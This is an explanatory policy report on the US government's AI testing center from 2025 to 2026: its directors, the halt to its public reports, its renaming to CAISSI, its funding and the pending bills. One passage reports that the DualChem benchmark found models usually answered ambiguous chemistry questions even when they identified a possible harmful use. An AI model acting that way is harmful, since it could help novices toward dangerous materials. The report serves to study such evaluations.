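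Carvao was right, however, about the purpose of the work. The institute's strategy had treated safety as a condition for benefiting from AI, while Lutnick treated security as a condition for selling it and left out the parts of the old program that served neither national security nor American industry. This was a turn away from safety as the institute had understood it, even though much of the testing continued. The change also outlasted the press release, since much the same list of duties appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's page under its later name.

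Carson ended his welcome by asking Congress to give the center "sufficient resources and authority." The reorganization had provided neither, and a future secretary could change the center's duties as easily as Lutnick had.

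## The center from July 2025 to December 2026

In the year after the June 2025 reorganization, the Trump administration gave the center more work, and three more leading AI companies agreed to let it test their models. In 2026 the administration also removed the center's director, stopped it from publishing its reports, renamed it again and asked its staff to report informally to the White House. None of this required a vote in Congress, which still had not established the center in law. The main House bill to do so would have prevented only the name change.

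### New tasks and new testing agreements

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center tasks, and NIST was still citing the plan a year later when it asked for money. In budget slides from June 2026, Szakal and a colleague described the center's work as testing commercial AI systems (including for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats), analyzing leading Chinese models, and assessing AI progress. They also listed a commercial goal of speeding up the adoption of American AI abroad. By then the center had published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, in line with the duties on foreign AI that Lutnick had added in 2025.

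The center's biggest gain came in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their models, which the center would review. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. Platformer traced the administration's new interest in testing to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to attack software that officials considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, and was discussing an executive order that could create a formal government review of new models.

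Platformer thought the result looked much like the Biden-era system that Trump officials had mocked. That fairly describes what the companies were doing, but the agreements were still voluntary, and no company had to act on the center's findings. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three agreements from its website without giving a reason, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 Transformer article that argued for a stronger center. The removal would not by itself have ended the agreements, and two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing models.

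### Two directors and a halt to public reports

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, and The Hill also blamed his ties to the company, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The administration was then in court defending its attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

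Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without explaining it. The Hill reported that the post had always been temporary, so the resignation may be less significant than the removal of Burns. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting head, and he still had both jobs in November.

In June, between these two departures, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The center had still not resumed publishing them in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

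The halt took away much of the center's influence. Only officials and the company tested can act on a private test, so it can't help a bank, for example, choose an AI supplier.

The center's research did continue. In October, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. It was the first test from a research partnership with the institute that began in February 2025. The questions are ambiguous because the same process might make a useful material or a dangerous one, and the test measures how much a model would help a novice. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject,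 but Scale published the results.

### The second renaming

Trump issued an executive order that told the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. He announced the Super Intelligence Force in early October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. NIST also renamed its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*.

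By 12 October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its duties stayed much the same, whereas Lutnick's renaming in 2025 had come with a new list of them. The new name is somewhat misleading, since researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and the center mostly tests models that companies already sell or are about to release.

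### A small part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

By July 2026 the administration had imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These decisions depended on what the models could do, and assessing that was the center's specialty, but Transformer found that the center was "only peripherally involved."

The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable, but according to Transformer, the real contest was among people with access to the president. They included White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March. Lutnick seems to have had less influence. The center apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall later held technical meetings with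 Anthropic and administration officials, but there is little sign that the test results affected the decision.

Transformer also looked at the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with these models. Both companies credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. This is weaker evidence of a small role, because companies choose what to put in such documents and the center may have reported its findings privately.

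The White House also left the center out of other work. When it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name the center among the agencies involved. In September, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November, the administration had not said who would check whether the companies comply, though the center would be an obvious choice.

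### Reporting to the White House

In October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job, to help manage the center.

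The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are compatible, but both rely on anonymous sources, and neither shows that the three officials have moved.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize the center's work or soften its findings to please the AI industry. The center is an office inside NIST and has no legal independence, although the AP story calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. The White House had already removed the center's director.

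Others argued that working closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The decisions on Mythos and Fable support the point about prominence. If a few people around the president decide what happens to a model, an office three levels down in the Commerce Department has little chance of being heard. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer thought the institute had more influence across government than the American center.

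The second part has some support too. At a House hearing in July, Kratsios said the center "can certainly benefit from more resources," particularly to recruit experts who could earn far more at private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But Congress decides how much the center gets, and a position close to the president is of limited use if the center cannot publish its findings.

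### Money from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2027

| Fiscal year | Money for the institute or center |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million |
| 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| 2027 (began 1 October 2026) | $28.0 million in the president's request; $20 million a year in the House bill to authorize the center |

As in 2024, the 2026 law set a maximum, "up to $10 million," according to Roll Call. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. It was for $10 million over two years, so Transformer counted half of it and put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Unlike an appropriation, a loan normally has to be repaid. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, offered and then withdrew an amendment to the House bill that covered the "reimbursement of loans."

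The president's budget request for 2027 would raise the center's funding from $11.0 million, NIST's own figure for the existing budget, to $28.0 million. It would cut the rest of NIST's laboratory programs by nearly 16 percent, so the laboratory total, including the center, would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House's draft spending bill would give the laboratories about the same total, $725.4 million, but Szakal's slides have no separate House figure for the center. In November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

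Estimates of how much more Britain spends differ mainly in whether they count the loan. Transformer compared the British institute's budget with the $15 million and found it almost six times as large. The Associated Press used the $10 million and got a ratio of about eight. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The higher ratio better reflects regular funding, and the lower one better reflects what the two bodies could spend in 2026. Allen's 2024 figures gave a ratio of six and a half without any loan, so the gap in regular funding has grown. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

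### The 2026 bills

Young and Cantwell introduced their new bill, S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 26 February 2026. It would require NIST to establish a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation within 90 days. Like the 2024 bill, it relies on voluntary cooperation and gives NIST no new enforcement power. It would also allow only the center and the company concerned to see material that the company gives the center in confidence. That could have kept some of the companies' data from White House officials, even if the center's staff reported to those officials.

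In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a much more ambitious House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would place the center under the Commerce Secretary without requiring it to be part of NIST. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would face new transparency rules, and the largest of these developers would have to hire licensed auditors. The center would license the auditors and receive their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Transformer reported that the draft would authorize $100 million for the center.

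The draft would also override many state AI laws, a provision most Democrats thought was too broad. Transformer judged that the dispute had "all but killed" the draft's chances in the current Congress. The draft's sponsors began introducing parts of it separately. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described one of these, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, 23 July), as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The act covers audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

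H.R. 9363 is narrower and has made more progress. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with three other Republicans and the Democrat Valerie Foushee (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032 and let the center hire up to 15 experts outside the normal process, at salaries as high as the vice president's.

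Obernolte called his bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because he could not yet say how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on experts. Transformer attributed the low figure to House rules, which prevented the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Brian Babin, the chairman of the House Science Committee, seemed to be referring to a similar constraint when he said he supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. As written, the bill would authorize less for the center than Trump had requested.

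None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and there is no sign that the full House or Senate had voted on any of them. Like their predecessors, they will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

### What H.R. 9363 would have prevented

Transformer argued that a statute would help insulate the center from political influence. The table below lists provisions of the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which can be compared with what happened in 2026. The committee adopted three further amendments, which only added subjects for the center to work on, such as standards for AI agents.

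| Event in 2026 | Would the bill have prevented it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The White House removes Burns | No | The Commerce Secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| The Commerce Department takes down its page on the testing agreements | No | The center must have a process for making agreements but need not publish them |
| The administration stops the center's public reports | No | The director "may" publish evaluations |
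| Fall resigns and NIST's director fills in | No | The only deadline is for appointing a director within three months of enactment |
| The center becomes CAISSI | Yes, officially | The bill fixes the name as the Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Staff report informally to the White House | No | The center must be in NIST, but its staff may work with the White House |
| The center has little influence on decisions about models | Perhaps | The White House must include the director in interagency work on AI policy |

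The committee weakened the bill's protection for publishing. Obernolte's original version would have required the center to publish its standards and guidelines (U.S. House of Representatives), though not its evaluations, but the committee dropped that requirement. The new text applies NIST's usual review procedures to the center's publications, which might help a director resist political edits, but a director who insisted on publishing could be fired the same day. Even if the center published nothing, the Secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the center's budget and on new AI capabilities that could affect national security.

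Even the table's one "yes" is modest. The administration could not have changed the center's legal name, but it could have used another name in practice, as it does when it calls the Defense Department the Department of War. The bill would also give the center its third new name in two years.

The bill would place the center in NIST, so a president could not formally move the whole office to the White House without Congress. But it could also bring the center into closer contact with the White House, because the director would have to consult the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, currently Kratsios, and could send findings straight to that office and the National Security Council. The bill does not restrict lending staff to the White House.

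The director's guaranteed place in interagency discussions might have helped when officials decided what to do about Mythos. It would have helped less if Transformer is right that the decision resulted from informal lobbying, since the bill gives the director no right to attend private conversations with the president's advisers. The bill also keeps the 2024 House bill's ban on using a company's information to regulate it, which could have made the center less useful. Export controls are a form of regulation, so Anthropic could have argued that officials were barred from using anything it had shared for the center's tests.

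The bill would do more to stop a hostile administration from closing the center or replacing its duties by press release, neither of which happened in 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary "shall establish" the center in NIST, and the center's duties are listed in the text, so an administration could not lawfully do either. The protection would last five years, after which the center would again depend on the administration's goodwill unless Congress renewed the law.
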